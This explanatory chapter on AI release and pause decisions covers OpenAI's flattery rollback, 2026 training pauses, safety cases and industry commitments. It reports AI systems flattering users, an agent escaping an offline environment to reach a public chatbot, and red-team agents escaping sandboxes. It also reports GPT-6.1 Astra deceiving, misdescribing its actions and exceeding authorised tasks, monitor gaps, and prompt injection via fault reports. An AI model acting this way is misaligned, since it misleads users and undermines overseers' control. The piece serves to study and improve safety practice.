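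Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery.

None of the release tests measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discouraged such behaviour. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because flattery tends to win approval. The trial relied on much the same signal as the new training reward, so it was likely to miss the same problems.

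OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

A tester's vague unease is weak evidence, but it can still justify a delay. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 75 percent of the flawed updates and 25 percent of the sound ones. Out of 400 updates, they would feel uneasy about 30 flawed ones and 90 sound ones, so an update that worries them has a 25 percent chance of being flawed. If a week's investigation would reveal any serious flaw, waiting is worthwhile whenever it would do less than a quarter of the harm of releasing a flawed update.

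Before this episode, the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI tested for deception and for hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress. It now promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates. The new rules did not give testers a veto.

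### Decisions to stop in 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back work several times between July and September 2026.

| Decision | Trigger | Had OpenAI set the trigger beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| July: employees lose access to a long-running model | Failures that existing tests had not captured | Apparently not |
| 7 August: a pause in work on Astra that missed stricter security requirements | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities | Yes, although it acted before it was sure |
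| August: a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra | Partly |
| September: an 11-day pause in training the most capable models | An agent got around its internet restrictions | It had a rule for stopping one activity, but apparently none for stopping them all |
| 28 September: the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations | It had named the type of problem, but any pass mark is unknown |

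The trigger for Astra comes closest to IEEE's advice. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the pause on the day OpenAI announced it. Under the threshold in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

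OpenAI took precautions as soon as it couldn't rule this out, and by 1 September it believed that Astra met the threshold. The definition still requires judgement because it does not specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its safeguards, but still released the model in September.

The two-week pause affected models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would wait longer, while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. The large run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had set new requirements. OpenAI described those requirements in general terms but did not publish a score that the evidence had to reach, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

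#### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI already had a 30-minute limit for dismissing the most severe alarms. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

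If the alarm was in the highest category, staff took much longer than the rule allowed. If it wasn't, the categories seem too lenient, because an agent had escaped from an environment meant to be sealed.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

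OpenAI itself judged that the repairs were good enough. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

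#### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model from the one that escaped in September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint reports that the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

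After the flattery episode, and before these tests, OpenAI had named deception as a possible reason to block a launch. It is less clear whether OpenAI had also set a minimum score. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse. Comparing a model with its predecessor is convenient, but an unsafe model can pass if the predecessor was also unsafe.

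The cancellation was also limited in scope. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to continue training the same base model for later versions, and chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. If that description is accurate, it is a good sign, because a company that treats cancelling a release as routine is more likely to do it again.

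### Making the case for safety

A company has to decide that it is safe enough to resume training after a pause or to release a model, and a *safety case* sets out the reasons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have used them for much longer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, because a model can do harm before its release.

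The company with the clinic booking service could write a small safety case for its coding agent.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not expose patients' records while it fixes faults. |
| Argument | The agent can reach records only during tasks that need them, and a program blocks any release that lets one clinic read another's records. |
| Evidence | Access expired correctly after all 2,000 trial tasks, and the program caught all 30 leaks that engineers had planted. |
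| Doubt | Somebody could hide instructions in a fault report that the agent reads while it has legitimate access to records. |

Catching all 30 planted leaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because by the rule of three the true miss rate could still be one in ten. The doubt is more serious because it concerns a route that the argument ignores. The company has to narrow its claim or change the design, perhaps by using a separate program, with no access to records, to read the reports.

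A long case can also seem stronger than it is. If a conclusion requires five independent claims to be true, and the company is 95 percent sure of each, it should be only about 77 percent sure of the conclusion. A manager who checks the claims one at a time may find each convincing and not notice that the conclusion is less certain.

Apollo's assessment of OpenAI has a similar structure. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight, whether strong tests can elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. If models can hide their reasoning, finding no attempts in the records is much less reassuring.

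#### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA, objected to this approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. She wanted safety engineers to try instead to show that the system is unsafe.

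Her evidence included the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the existing one had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left many hazards open or unclassified when it handed over its work.

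The Nimrod's safety case failed in the way Leveson feared, but its failure is less useful for comparing methods, since the same people might have done an equally careless hazard analysis. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and suggested calling them "risk cases". A new AI model has no 30-year record like the Nimrod's, but a developer whose last three models caused no disaster may similarly assume that the fourth is safe.

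Supporters of safety cases can reply that a company should appoint someone to attack the case, so that at least one person has a reason to look for faults. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had approved BAE's work without reading the reports. Reviewers need time, access to the evidence and a reason to care whether they find anything. A company could test them by planting a serious error in a draft and seeing whether they report it.

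### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, the day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that these should ideally be full safety cases. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

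1. The training team writes a case that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Somebody else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the report.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
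5. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that might invalidate the case also triggers a plan to pause the runs it affects.

The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's objection, and the vetoes let named people stop a run. The procedure also follows IEEE's advice to start early and choose triggers in advance. It falls short on impartiality, because everyone with a veto is a senior employee of the company that wants the trained model. Bu reports that internal oversight bodies would see the safety case and auditors would get enough access to check it, but neither would have a veto.

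The automatic pause might not have helped in September. It takes effect when staff fail to acknowledge an alarm, so the run would have continued if they had acknowledged the alarm promptly and then discussed it for two hours. Under a stricter rule, the alarm itself would pause the run, and staff would restart it only after establishing that the alarm was false. False alarms would then interrupt runs more often.

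*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, it described its outside evaluators' work as complementing its safety cases, which suggests it had begun using them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

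### Promises under commercial pressure

Most of these checks depend on a company keeping its word when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also said pausing had hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

A company might not pause even when a pause would benefit society. Suppose a pause costs the company £100 million and lowers the chance of a £10 billion accident by 3 percentage points. The expected saving is £300 million, so the pause is worthwhile for society. But if the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, its expected saving is £60 million, and it would expect to lose money by pausing. Liability laws can change this by making the company pay for more of the damage, and common rules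 can reduce the cost of pausing by making competitors pause too.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge when it took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

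Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but every developer could use it, and if they all did, none would pause. It also weakens the main benefit of setting a trigger in advance, since whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on how well its rivals are doing. A company without a firm pledge can still choose to slow down. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

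OpenAI's promises about outside evaluators also became weaker in practice, according to thezvi. In September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. thezvi argues that the November agreements don't meet that standard, although OpenAI calls them a first phase. California sued OpenAI that month, accusing it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety and citing 80 incidents. These are allegations, but a court case could bring out internal evidence that voluntary reports omit.

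Developers have also started to propose common rules. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Its standards would resemble the industry-wide ones that IEEE hoped review boards would follow. OpenAI has also proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to a report on 1 December 2026. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before any model passed an agreed capability threshold.

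OpenAI wants to base these thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. If the model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A developer can measure perplexity during training, before the model has tools or users, so it could serve as an early trigger.

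OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.
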